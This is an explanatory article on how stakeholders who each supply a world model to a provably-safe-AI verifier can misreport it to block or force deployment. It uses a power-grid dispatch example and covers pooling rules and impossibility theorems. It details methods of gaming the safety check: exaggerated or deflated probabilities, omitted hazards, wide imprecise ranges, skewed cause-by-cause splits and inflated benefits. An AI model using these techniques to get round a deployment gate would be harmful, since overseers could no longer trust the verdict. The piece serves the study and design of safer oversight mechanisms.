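# Strategic misreporting of beliefs when stakeholders supply their own world models

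## World models, safety checks and three ways to combine them

Strategic misreporting of beliefs means submitting a forecast, or a model of how some part of the world works, that the sender does not believe, in order to change a decision. It can happen wherever people with an interest in a decision also supply the information for it. It could matter a good deal for some proposals for provably safe AI that let an AI system act only after a mathematical check against a model of the world shows that harm is unlikely enough. When several parties each supply such a model, any of them can try to get the verdict it wants by misreporting its own.

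### The parts of the check

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave these proposals a common definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want a quantitative guarantee of safety because testing can miss dangerous behaviour. Three components produce this guarantee. A world model describes mathematically what would happen, and with what probability, if the AI system acted in a given way. A safety specification formally states which outcomes are unacceptable and the maximum probability allowed for them. A verifier proves the probability, or at least a bound on the probability, that the system's policy (the rule by which it chooses its actions) breaks the specification, given the world model.

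*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) listed real-time power dispatch, which means deciding from moment to moment how much power each plant feeds into the grid so that supply matches demand, among its candidate applications. Suppose an AI system is to take over dispatch in one region, and that this affects four parties: the grid operator, the owner of a wind farm, the owner of a gas plant, and a hospital. The world model covers demand, wind, storms that bring down lines, and the chance that a plant fails to start. The specification might be that the hospital's chance of losing power for more than an hour in the coming year must not exceed 1%. That 1% is the harm limit, the highest probability of harm at which a policy still passes. If the verifier works through the model and returns 0.4%, the AI system may start work.

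In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal version, given in an appendix, a policy maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next, because some uncertainty has no probabilities attached (economists call this Knightian uncertainty). The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, which in the grid example is the probability of harm. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result is in a permissible range.

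Everything the verifier proves is relative to the model, so it matters who wrote the model. Small errors in it add up quickly. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A dispatcher that acts once an hour takes 8,760 steps a year. With ε at one in 100,000, the guarantee is about 91.6%, which is too weak to show that a harm limit of 1% is met. To keep model error alone from using up the whole 1%, ε would have to be below roughly one in 870,000.

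### One model or several

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows a single world model, a set of them or a distribution over them, and the same goes for specifications. They think the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. In their account, the developer must state every assumption behind the guarantee, and the regulator and the public can then challenge those assumptions. They also hope that proof certificates will help parties who distrust one another to cooperate, much as mutual verification helped several nuclear treaties.

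A certificate shows that the conclusion follows from the model, but it does not settle disputes about the model itself. The paper does not consider what happens when parties supply rival models, let alone dishonest ones. Its sets and distributions represent the modeller's own uncertainty, so nobody in its setting gains by adding an extra possibility to a set. For example, the modeller may describe a person's behaviour as a set of possibilities and have the verifier check the specification against each one.

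The research programme closest to the framework has the same gap. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, gave £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, with David Dalrymple as its first director. In his original thesis, Dalrymple planned for diverse groups of stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks and decide whether each new deployment should go ahead. In October 2024, ARIA issued a call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), to find out how this might work, with £3.4 million for two to six teams over up to 18 months. ARIA invited economists, lawyers and social and political scientists to work on topics including bargaining solutions for irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' "goals, risk tolerances, and preferences".

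Everything on that list concerns what people want. The call contains nothing about stakeholders who disagree over facts or report strategically. The closest it comes is a suggestion that teams might "game out" or "red-team" the governance structures of a research organisation that ARIA was planning to fund at the time. One of the projects ARIA went on to support, Markus Brill's, is titled "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems".

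The programme has changed a lot since. ARIA cancelled its £18 million machine-learning strand and moved the money into tools for formal modelling and proof. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and in her revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she concedes that timely international agreement on this kind of gatekeeping has become less likely. Applications now centre on cybersecurity, where ARIA is backing eight projects with £22 million, according to its programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. The sociotechnical strand survives, and Ammann still frames it around eliciting and aggregating preferences, though she names mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for self-interested participants, as a literature to draw on. A neighbouring strand on human-AI interaction is meant to help stakeholders articulate their assumptions, including where knowledge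 is spread across several parties. That is closer to the problem of strategic misreporting, but it assumes that the parties only need help sharing what they know. The programme ends in late 2027.

Leaving out the facts is a bigger omission than it looks, because facts and values enter the check through the same inequality. Suppose the hospital wanted a harm limit of 0.5% but had to accept 1%, and it believes the true risk is 0.8%. It can't change the limit, but it can double the risk in its model. The reported 1.6% then fails the 1% limit, just as 0.8% would have failed a 0.5% limit. The parties can therefore use their models to reopen whatever they settled in bargaining over risk tolerances. In general, a party that believes the risk is b and wants a limit of e′ instead of the agreed limit e can report b × e/e′.

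### Consensus, mixture and per-party rules

Neither the framework nor ARIA's call includes a rule for combining rival models. The obvious options fall into three families. For n parties, let h_i be the probability of harm that the verifier finds when it checks the policy against party i's model, and let e be the harm limit. For the grid, suppose that h_i is 0.4% under the operator's honest model, 0.3% under the wind-farm owner's, 0.5% under the gas-plant owner's and 0.8% under the hospital's.

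| Rule | The policy passes if | Who sets specification and limit | Grid example, honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, every-model version | max h_i ≤ e | The parties jointly, or a regulator | 0.8% against 1%: approved |
| Consensus, agreed-facts version | h ≤ e in a shared model that holds only the hazards all parties accept | The parties jointly, or a regulator | Depends on the list of hazards |
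| Mixture | pooled h ≤ e | The parties jointly, or a regulator | 0.5% against 1%: approved |
| Per-party | h_i ≤ e_i for all parties, or for at least k of the n | Each party for itself | If the hospital's own limit is 0.5% and the others' is 1%: rejected if all must sign, approved if three of four suffice |

Under the every-model version of consensus, one party can add a danger to the safety check by including it in its own model, while under the agreed-facts version, one party can remove a danger by refusing to accept it. For example, if the wind-farm owner does not accept that ice stops turbines, icing is left out of the shared model and the computed risk to the hospital falls, whatever the other three parties believe.

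The mixture rule needs a weight w_i for each party, with the weights summing to one, and a way to average. The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities, h = Σ w_i h_i, which gives 0.5% for the grid with equal weights. The geometric pool averages the logarithms and then rescales so that the probabilities again sum to one. If G is the weighted geometric mean of the h_i and G′ is that of the 1 − h_i, the pooled figure is h = G/(G + G′), or about 0.47% here. The two pools give similar results when the reports are honest and fairly similar, but they diverge when somebody reports an extreme figure. Theorists have proved that no pool has every property one would like. With the geometric pool, the parties also have to agree beforehand whether to average their whole models or only their harm figures, because the choice generally changes the result. It makes no difference with the linear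 pool.

Every-model consensus and per-party sign-off differ in who sets the specification and the limit. If all parties must sign and all use the same specification and limit, the two tests are identical, because the largest h_i is below e exactly when every h_i is. Under every-model consensus, a party contributes only a description of the world, so to stop the policy it has to make a factual claim, which somebody might later compare with what happened. Under per-party sign-off, it can set its own limit at zero and refuse openly, without lying. This gives parties less reason to misreport their beliefs but makes it easier for them to block a policy. Requiring k signatures out of n addresses only the blocking.

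Blocking means getting a policy rejected that would have passed under honest reports, and forcing means getting one approved that would have been rejected. Both are defined relative to what the parties honestly believe, which may be wrong. If everyone underrates a danger, getting a policy rejected for selfish reasons still counts as blocking, even if it prevents a real disaster.

The most obvious way for a party to force a policy through is to understate its harm, but under the usual form of specification the party can also overstate the harm that would occur without the AI. Dalrymple suggested counting a person as harmed by the AI only if that person would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing, and Ammann keeps a similar comparison. This is sensible, since nobody should blame a new dispatcher for outages that would have happened anyway, but it makes the verdict depend partly on the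 model of what happens without the AI. A wind-farm owner who wants the new dispatcher can describe the present control room as likely to fail in the same storms, so that those outages are not counted as harm from the AI.

### Disagreement, error and misreporting

Party i believes the probability of harm is b_i and reports h_i. Two parties disagree sincerely when b_i and b_j differ and each reports what it believes. A party makes an honest error when it reports b_i and b_i is wrong. It misreports when h_i differs from b_i. The other parties see only h_i, so they can't tell whether the hospital's 0.8%, twice the average of the other three, reflects sincere disagreement, an honest error or misreporting.

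Some cases are hard to classify under these definitions. An owner who has convinced himself that his turbines never ice up is making an honest error, though the effect on the verdict is the same as if he had lied. A party that has five respectable forecasts of winter demand and submits the one that suits it is misreporting if it does not think that forecast is the best, but an auditor would struggle to prove it. Dalrymple and colleagues would like human experts to audit world models fully. Such an audit should catch an equation that contradicts physics, but it is much less likely to catch a failure rate that a party has moved from the middle of the range disputed by experts to one end.

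A party can also misreport by claiming to know less than it does, because the formal definition of a world model lets a model return a set of distributions. This raises the party's reported harm without asserting any false probability. If the hospital's engineers privately put the chance of a particular line failure at 2%, they can write "anywhere between 0 and 20%" into the model, and a verifier that has to guarantee safety in the worst case will use the 20%. This is as much misreporting as a false point estimate, but it is harder to catch because almost any outcome is compatible with a wide enough range.

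### Why a party would misreport

The familiar motive for misreporting is a stake in the decision, meaning what a party gains or loses from the verdict itself, apart from any payment for its forecast. The gas-plant owner earns money when the grid calls for backup power, and expects the new dispatcher to call for less of it. He believes the risk to the hospital is 0.5%, but under the every-model rule he can make the policy fail by reporting 3%. The wind-farm owner expects to sell more and so has the opposite interest. Such parties care only whether the pooled probability falls above or below the limit, so a party unsure of what the others will report has reason to exaggerate by a wide margin.

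A party with nothing to gain can also misreport, out of a sincere wish to pull the pooled model towards its own belief. Suppose the hospital wants the shared figure to be right and is confident that the right figure is 0.8%. The other three parties average 0.4%, and each party has a quarter of the weight in a linear pool. If the hospital reports honestly, the pooled figure is 0.5%, which it considers too low. To bring the pool to b_i when the others average r, a party has to report h_i = (b_i − (1 − w_i)r)/w_i. The hospital therefore has to report 2%, two and a half times its actual belief. The policy still passes at 0.8%, but with a limit of 0.6% the misreport would have blocked it. Every-model consensus removes this reason to misreport, since the party with the highest belief gets its figure by reporting honestly and nobody else can bring the maximum down.

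The distinction affects which remedies work. A rule that makes parties declare their interests, or excludes those who have any, targets misreporting by people with a stake in the outcome. It doesn't stop a disinterested expert from inflating a figure to outweigh colleagues. Excluding interested parties also loses information, because the gas-plant owner probably knows better than anyone else in the region how often his plant fails to start.

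## How far one false report can change the verdict

This hypothetical example adds a fifth party to the grid, a water company whose pumps run on electricity. It gives each party a weight of 0.2 and tightens the harm limit to one in a thousand (0.001) per year. The figures are original arithmetic, not findings from a study. Four parties honestly report the same belief. The fifth shares that belief but wants the opposite verdict. How far does it have to move its report to get that verdict?

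### Blocking a safe policy

Suppose all five believe that the probability of harm is 0.0001, a tenth of the limit, and the gas-plant owner wants to stop the new dispatcher. Under the linear pool, the other four contribute 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.00008, so he has to supply the remaining 0.00092. With a weight of 0.2, he needs to report more than 0.0046. The general condition is the hospital's earlier formula with the limit e in place of its belief (r is again the others' average and w the party's weight):

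h > (e − (1 − w)r)/w.

A figure of 0.0046 is 46 times what he believes, but it doesn't sound outlandish. It means one long outage in about 217 years instead of one in 10,000, and a few years of operation can't refute that. The two probabilities are also so close that a payment for accurate forecasts would have to be very large to outweigh his stake. Low reports from the others barely help. Even if all four reported zero, he could still block with any report above e/w = 0.005. With equal weights, e/w is the harm limit times the number of parties.

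A party loses this power only if its weight is so small that even a report of certain harm leaves the pool within the limit, which requires w + (1 − w)r ≤ e. With r at 0.0001 and equal weights, that takes 1,111 parties. Stricter limits make the problem worse because a smaller exaggeration is enough to exceed them.

The geometric pool is much harder to push upwards. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes it most simply as an average of log-odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). The pooled odds have to rise about tenfold to reach the limit. Since the gas-plant owner has only a fifth of the weight, he has to raise his own odds by that factor to the fifth power, or about 100,000. This takes him from one in 10,000 to odds of roughly ten to one, a probability of about 0.91. The condition is

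odds(h) > odds(r) × (odds(e)/odds(r))^(1/w).

An owner who calls a long outage almost certain when four others put it at one in 10,000 will attract attention. That protection shrinks quickly if he finds an ally, because two parties misreporting together can block the policy by reporting only about 0.031 each. It also shrinks when the policy is closer to the limit. If the other four report 0.0005, a single party can block the policy by reporting about 0.016.

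When four of five stakeholders report 0.0001, the fifth can't change a verdict based on the median, because the median is 0.0001 whatever he reports. In an example from *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), an evaluator who thinks the right rating is 3 reports a lower one, which pulls the average from 5 to 4 but leaves the median at 6. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) notes that no participant in Francis Galton's weight-guessing experiment could have moved the median in the direction they wanted by giving a false guess.

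Both examples assume that people want the group's figure to be close to their own, but the gas-plant owner wants it above the limit of 0.001, whatever the true figure is. If two of the others report 0.0001 and two report 0.01, his report decides which side of the limit the median falls on. He believes the figure is 0.0001, but by reporting 0.01 he can raise the median to 0.01 and make the verdict "block".

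One false report changes the verdict most easily under every-model consensus, where any report above 0.001 blocks the policy. If all parties must sign, he can block it by refusing. If three signatures out of five are enough and everyone uses the same limit, the policy passes exactly when the median report is within that limit, so he is as powerless as he is under the median rule. Under the agreed-facts version, inventing a hazard doesn't help him because the others won't accept it. He could still block the policy if protective facts also needed everyone's agreement, for example by refusing to accept that the hospital's emergency generators start reliably.

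### Forcing a dangerous policy through

Now suppose all five parties believe that the probability of harm is 0.01, ten times the limit, and the wind-farm owner wants approval. Under the linear pool, a report of zero from the owner still leaves the pooled figure at 0.008, because a party can lower the pool by at most its weight times its honest figure, which is 0.002 here. One party can therefore force approval only when the others' average is already close to the limit. With a limit e of 0.001 and a weight w of 0.2, that average must be no more than e/(1 − w) = 0.00125.

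The geometric pool resists high reports but is very sensitive to low ones. The wind-farm owner has to divide his odds by roughly 100,000, to about one in ten million. If he reports zero, the pool is zero, whatever the others report. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect and treats its absence as a disadvantage of the linear pool, since a veto lets every member rule out an outcome it detests. In a safety check, however, the vetoed outcome is the accident, which can still happen after the veto removes it from the model.

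Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, define the geometric pool only for reports that give every possibility a positive probability, because otherwise the parties' zeros could together rule out every possibility. This excludes a report of zero but allows one in ten million. If the minimum allowed report were one in 100,000, the wind-farm owner could bring the pool down only to about 0.0025, and the policy would still fail. But that minimum would also prevent a party from reporting an honest estimate of one in a million. Much of the geometric pool's appeal is that it gives weight to low probabilities, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* suggests this as a reason why it typically beats the linear pool on real forecasts.

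The median and every-model consensus stay at 0.01. Every-model consensus has this protection only if somebody else knows about the danger. If only the wind-farm owner knew that his turbines froze, and the other four honestly reported 0.0001, he could force approval by reporting 0.0001 too.

Under the agreed-facts version, he can change the verdict without reporting a number. If icing accounts for 0.0095 of the 0.01 risk, his refusal to accept it cuts the computed risk to 0.0005, and the policy passes.

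| Rule | Blocking when the other four report 0.0001 | Forcing when the other four report 0.01 | When one party can change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Report above 0.0046 | Impossible | Blocking: if w + (1 − w)r > e. Forcing: if (1 − w)r ≤ e |
| Geometric pool | Report above about 0.91 | Report below about one in ten million | Always, with a report that is extreme enough |
| Median | Impossible | Impossible | Only if two of the others are within the limit and two above it |
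| Consensus, every-model | Report above 0.001 | Impossible | Blocking: always. Forcing: only if all the others are within the limit |
| Consensus, agreed-facts | Impossible if only hazards need agreement | Deny the main hazard | Forcing: if the hazards that remain are within the limit |
| Per-party, all must sign | Refuse to sign | Impossible | As for every-model consensus |
| Per-party, three of five | Impossible | Impossible | If exactly two of the others sign |

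These figures assume that the other four reports stay fixed. When everyone misreports under the linear pool, reported beliefs polarise, according to *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024).

The median looks best in this table, but it can also suppress a correct warning. Suppose the water company honestly reports 0.01 because it has found a fault that the other four have missed. The linear pool rises to 0.00208 and the policy fails, as it does under every-model consensus. The median stays at 0.0001 and the geometric pool reaches only about 0.00025, so the policy passes under both. A pooling rule uses only the reported numbers, not the reasons for them, so it can't resist a lone exaggerator without also resisting a lone party that is right.

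### A sincere outlier in earthquake forecasts

Engineers ran into this problem in the mid-1980s, when Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plant sites in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. They ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's mean hazard figures were far higher. A National Research Council panel pointed out that when figures span several orders of magnitude, the largest ones dominate their average.

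Livermore had asked several experts how ground shaking weakens with distance. In a later standard for applying the two studies to its own sites, the US Department of Energy noted that one expert's model could dominate the upper end of Livermore's results, particularly at rock sites (DOE 1992). A reviewer whose comments appear with the standard estimated that including this expert raised the peak acceleration used in the guidelines by 25 to 40%.

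Nothing in these documents suggests that the expert was misreporting. Critics objected that he had adapted western data to the east and questioned how well his model fitted eastern records. The working group behind the DOE standard based its correction on results that excluded his input, and by then he had altered his model. The group also judged the median curves the most stable. His input did not account for the whole gap between the studies, however. Livermore eventually traced the gap to the way the experts' inputs were elicited, and according to the National Research Council panel, allowing for this reduced it from orders of magnitude to small factors.

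More recent hazard maps have the same weakness. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps* carry a warning that outlying branches of the model can dominate the averaged hazard. If even a sincere report can have this effect, a party that understands the arithmetic can produce it deliberately.

### Where in a model the distortion can sit

So far each party has reported a single number. In practice it would submit a model, and the verifier would compute the number from it. This gives the party more places to introduce a distortion.

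The simplest thing to misreport is a probability, or several. Suppose a long outage at the hospital requires a severe cold spell, a misjudgement by the dispatcher, a line failure and a generator that won't start. If each has a probability of 10% given the ones before it, the chance of harm is 0.0001. To reach 0.0046, the gas-plant owner can raise each of the four from 10% to just over 26%. An auditor who checks them one at a time might accept every change as a matter of judgement. Under every-model consensus, he only needs to raise each to 18%. Under the geometric pool, he would have to raise each to nearly 98%, which no auditor would miss.

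A party can also add or leave out a causal pathway. The gas-plant owner might add a software fault that disables several substations at once, with a probability of one in 200 a year. This alone is enough to block under the linear pool. Even if the fault were real, there would be about a 90% chance of not seeing it for 20 years, so a long quiet period would be weak evidence against it. Leaving out a pathway lets a party get down to one in ten million without having to defend that figure, as when the wind-farm owner submits a model in which turbines don't freeze.

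With the geometric pool, a party can even distort the result while reporting its true total risk, by misreporting how that risk divides among causes. This works if the parties pool their whole models cause by cause. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that this can give a different total from pooling the harm figures alone. Suppose all five parties put the total risk at 0.0015, but three attribute 0.0014 to icing and 0.0001 to storms, and the other two say the reverse. Pooling the totals gives 0.0015, and the policy fails. Pooling cause by cause gives about 0.00078, and the policy passes, although every party believes the risk is above the limit.

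The wind-farm owner can exploit this when everyone believes the risk is 0.01, with 0.0099 from icing and 0.0001 from storms. He also reports a total of 0.01, but assigns only 0.00000002 to icing and the rest to storms. The pooled risk drops to about 0.00098, just under the limit. Anyone comparing only the totals would see all five parties agree. The linear pool can't be manipulated this way because, as Dietrich and List point out, its figure for an event depends only on what the parties report for that event.

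Third, a party can misreport the size of the harm. If the specification counts only outages of more than an hour, reporting that typical outages last 70 minutes instead of 50 turns many harmless events into violations without changing the probability that anything fails. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a more general definition in an appendix, where an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than a default level of welfare and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. The default is part of the model, so a party that wants approval can describe two-hour outages as normal for the hospital, and a two-hour outage then no longer falls below the default.

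### Ranges that look like prudence

The hardest distortion to challenge is one that widens the set of behaviours the verifier must cover. Dalrymple and colleagues favour using such sets for human behaviour, partly because an accurate model of people might be too complicated for anyone to understand. They also say a world model should, where feasible, conservatively overestimate the relevant effects. Both recommendations are sensible for an honest modeller, but they mean that modellers will tend to use sets where they know least, and that a party can present almost any addition to a set as caution.

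Suppose the gas-plant owner adds to his model a control-room operator who disconnects the hospital by mistake and ignores every alarm, making a long outage almost certain. If the owner had to give this behaviour a probability, he might have to defend a figure like one in 100,000, and it would hardly affect the result. If he instead includes it in a set of possible behaviours, it needs no probability, and it alone brings his model's worst-case harm close to 1. If the rule pools worst cases, that is enough to block even under the geometric pool, even though he hasn't claimed that the mistake is likely.

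The other parties can object that such an operator is wildly improbable, but that is consistent with the model. To refute it, they would have to show that the behaviour is impossible, which is rarely true of anything people might do. Monitoring deployed systems, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, won't settle the matter either, because a set this wide fits almost any record. Paying for accurate forecasts won't help, because the model gives no probability to score.

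A different way of pooling may not help either. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) surveys approaches that include pooling through imprecise probabilities, in which a group's opinion can be a set. If that set contains every reported model and the verifier has to show that the AI meets the specification under each one, the result is every-model consensus again. A more promising reply is to put the same reckless operator into the model of the existing control room. If the hospital loses power there too, the operator's behaviour is a poor reason to reject the AI. This works only when the specification compares the AI with the status quo, and it doesn't address behaviours that people might show only in response to the AI.

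### Overstated benefits

Exaggerated benefits can change the verdict if approval depends on whether benefits outweigh harms, but not if it depends only on the probability of harm. Suppose all five parties expect the dispatcher to save £2 million a year and cause £5 million of damage, so honest reports lead to rejection. Under the linear pool, the wind-farm owner can force approval by reporting savings of £20 million, which raises the pooled benefit to £5.6 million. He was limited before because he couldn't report a probability of harm below zero, but a claimed benefit has no upper limit, so a large enough claim can force approval under the linear pool at any weight above zero.

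## What is proved about pooling rules

In the five-party examples, which covered only a few pooling rules, a single party could change the verdict under each rule in at least some circumstances. There is also a proof that, under any rule that pools whole models, some party can sometimes pull the pool towards its own belief by misreporting.

### The impossibility theorem

*The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023) proves that no pooling rule can be non-manipulable, consensus-preserving and non-dictatorial once the parties assign probabilities to more than a single proposition and its negation. A rule is non-manipulable if no party can move the pooled probability of any proposition towards its own belief by misreporting its beliefs. It is consensus-preserving if it adopts the parties' probabilities whenever they all submit the same ones. It is non-dictatorial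 if no single party's reported probabilities always become the pooled ones.

It is easy for a rule to meet any two of the three conditions: being non-manipulable, preserving consensus and having no dictator. A rule that always adopts the grid operator's model is non-manipulable and preserves consensus, but it makes the operator a dictator. A rule that ignores every report and uses a fixed model is non-manipulable and has no dictator, but it overrides the parties even when they all agree. Averaging preserves consensus and has no dictator, but the hospital could manipulate it by reporting 2% instead of 0.8%.

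The first of the proof's four steps shows that the pooled probability of icing can depend only on what the parties report about icing. If it also depended on what the hospital reports about storms, the hospital could choose between two models that both give icing a 2% probability but produce different pooled figures for icing, say 1% and 1.5%. If it believed the first model, it would submit the second, because that moves the pooled figure closer to 2%. Similar arguments cover the other cases.

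Next, if every party gives icing a probability of zero, the pooled probability must also be zero. This follows directly when the parties submit identical models, because the rule preserves consensus. By the first step, the pooled probability of icing does not depend on their reports about other events, so it is still zero when they disagree about everything else.

The third step uses an older theorem by Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981), which shows that only linear pools with fixed weights have both of these properties. The theorem holds because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. If an outage can result from icing or from storms but not both, the pooled probability of an outage must equal the sum of the pooled probabilities for the two causes. Each of these three probabilities depends only on the reports about its own event, and only a weighted average makes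 them add up for every possible set of reports.

Finally, a linear pool is manipulable unless one party is a dictator, meaning that it has all the weight. The four honest grid reports of 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.8% average 0.5%. Suppose the hospital, which reported 0.8%, had instead believed 0.5%. Reporting 0.5% would bring the pool to 0.425%, while reporting 0.8% would bring it to exactly 0.5%, so the hospital would do better to misreport. The same can happen to any party whose weight lies strictly between zero and one, and there is always such a party unless there is a dictator.

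Dietrich and List think the other two conditions are too compelling to drop. Weakening consensus preservation doesn't help much either, because the theorem still holds if the pool has to follow a consensus only when all parties are certain about everything. However, dictatorship is less absurd for a regulator than for a committee of equals. A safety agency could write the world model itself. If it ignored the parties, they would have nothing to gain by misreporting, but the agency would lose what the gas-plant owner knows about his plant. If it revised its model in response to their reports, its judgement would become a pooling rule, and the theorem would apply unless the agency was willing to overrule a unanimous group.

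### Why a world model falls outside the exception

The exception is a single yes-or-no question, such as whether there will be a long outage this year. The third step of the proof needs at least two mutually exclusive events whose probabilities add up to that of another uncertain event, and a single yes-or-no question has no such events. With an odd number of parties, the median then meets all three conditions. A party whose belief is above the median can't raise the median by reporting a higher figure, and reporting a figure below the median can only move the median further from that party's belief.

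A world model covers many questions, and medians taken separately for each question may contradict one another. The invented figures below show three parties' probabilities for a long outage from each of two mutually exclusive causes.

| Party | Icing | Storms | Either cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Wind-farm owner | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Hospital | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
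| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Each party's total is the sum of its figures for icing and storms, but the median of the totals differs from the sum of the two medians. With a harm limit of 0.5%, the policy passes if the regulator adds the medians and fails if it takes the median of the totals, so whoever chooses the method also decides the verdict.

Physical quantities in world models, such as peak demand, cause the same problem. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* gives the example of three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the two. Their median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but their median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. The averages are inconsistent too. The paper proves that when three or more variables are linked in this way, no non-manipulable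 rule can accept every consistent set of reports, always give consistent results, treat the parties equally and be neutral between any two positions that divide the group.

One way to restore consistency is to take medians only for the basic variables and calculate everything else from them. A party then can't pull the pooled figure for a basic variable towards its own, but it can still manipulate the figures calculated from the medians. In the table, the medians for icing and storms add up to 0.2%, while the hospital believes the total is 0.9%. It can get that total by reporting 0.8% for storms instead of the 0.1% it believes, which raises the median for storms to 0.8%. Dietrich and List's version for probabilities also has to assume that the basic events are independent. On a real grid they often aren't, since the same cold spell can freeze turbines and raise demand.

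The inconsistency also disappears if the parties rank in the same order on every variable, because the same party is then always in the middle and the medians reproduce its model. A regulator can't rely on this, since any party can break the order by reporting one figure that changes its rank.

Switching to the geometric pool doesn't avoid the problem. In the preprint *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers*, Feys (2026) asks how investors could jointly choose a trading algorithm's pricing formula and applies the answer to opinion pools. The geometric pool has the special advantage of giving the same result whether the parties update on new evidence before or after pooling. According to Feys, when there are three or more outcomes, no pool with this property is strategy-proof if it also treats the parties equally, varies continuously with their reports and responds to them.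 A party can calculate a false report that moves the pool exactly onto its own belief. With two outcomes, median-based rules can again be strategy-proof.

A regulator can stay within the exception by not pooling the models. The verifier checks the policy against each model separately, and the regulator takes the median of the harm figures. But the regulator then has no shared model to compare with later events, and the contradictions can return if the regulator sets separate limits for linked harms, such as outages from icing, from storms and from either.

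### Exaggeration among parties who want the same thing

Dietrich and List's definition of manipulation concerns opportunities to manipulate. It assumes nothing about what the parties want, so it can't predict what they will report. In *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, Christopher Chambers, Federico Echenique and Takashi Hayashi add preferences under which the parties have no conflict of interest, and find that the parties still exaggerate.

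In the basic example, a group divides its wealth between two assets, one that pays out if an event happens and one that pays out if it doesn't. The members all want the group to be as rich as possible, and they have the same attitude to risk, but they disagree about how likely the event is. A planner averages the probabilities they report and invests as if the average were the true probability. If utility is the logarithm of wealth and both assets cost the same, the best share of wealth to bet on the event equals its probability. A member who thinks the probability is 0.3 therefore wants the average to be 0.3.

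If two members have beliefs of 0.1 and 0.3, honest reports give a pool of 0.2. The second member wants 0.3 and can get it by reporting 0.5. The first then wants to bring the pool back to 0.1, which would take a report of −0.3, so it reports 0, the lowest figure allowed. The second now has to report 0.6 to bring the pool back to 0.3. Reports of 0 and 0.6 are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither member can do better by changing its own report. If the first member went back to its honest report of 0.1, the pool would rise to 0.35, even further from what it wants.

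The second member wins because the first cannot report below 0. If both beliefs were above 0.5, the member with the lower belief would win because the other could not report above 1. If one belief were below 0.5 and the other above, the members would report 0 and 1, and the pool would be 0.5 whatever their exact beliefs.

For n parties with equal weights and beliefs b_1 to b_n, the equilibrium pool is

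median(b_1, …, b_n, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n).

The list has 2n − 1 entries, so the median is the nth smallest. If every party puts the probability of harm below 1/n, the n beliefs are the n smallest entries, so the median is the highest belief. The mixture rule then gives the same figure as every-model consensus would with honest reports.

With five parties, 1/n is 20%, far above any risk a safety regulator is likely to consider. In the four-party grid example, honest reports average 0.5%. In equilibrium, the hospital reports 3.2% and the other three report zero, so the pool is 0.8%, the hospital's belief. Under every-model consensus, the regulator would get the same figure and also learn what the other three believe.

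Unlike an investment, a safety check can only pass or fail, but the five-party arithmetic gives the same result. Under a linear pool, any party whose weight exceeds the limit can block a policy by reporting that harm is certain. Among parties who want the limit enforced according to their own beliefs, a policy therefore passes only if none of them thinks it is too dangerous.

#### How much depends on the assumptions

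The median formula assumes logarithmic utility, two possible outcomes, and parties who know one another's beliefs while the planner doesn't. It also assumes that the parties are stubborn, meaning that they don't take one another's beliefs as evidence. The logarithm matters least, because with two outcomes the argument needs only that each party wants the pool as close as possible to its own belief. Knowledge of the others' beliefs matters more, because a party that misjudges them may overshoot. Stubbornness also matters, because if the wind-farm owner took the hospital's concern as a reason to worry, there would be less disagreement to exaggerate.

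With three or more outcomes, exaggeration can leave everyone worse off. In an example from the paper, one party gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 1/2 and 1/2. The honest average is 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. In equilibrium, the first party reports 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the second reports 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so each outcome gets a pooled probability of 1/3. Both parties would prefer the honest average. Each underreports B, the outcome they agree on, because the other's report already supports it. The paper shows that such equilibria correspond to pool betting on a horse race, where every bettor has the same amount to stake and the pooled probabilities are the odds.

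The geometric pool has no equilibrium in the two-party game if reports can come arbitrarily close to 0 and 1. This follows from its formula, under which a party can always cancel the other's exaggeration with a larger one of its own. The escalation stops only at the minimum and maximum reports the regulator imposes.

Without payments, no game can guarantee the average of the parties' true beliefs as its only equilibrium outcome. Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi prove that if a rule's result is the only equilibrium outcome of some game, that result can't change when the parties' beliefs move towards it. The average doesn't meet this condition. Beliefs of 0.1 and 0.3 average 0.2, but if the second party's belief moves to 0.2, the average drops to 0.15.

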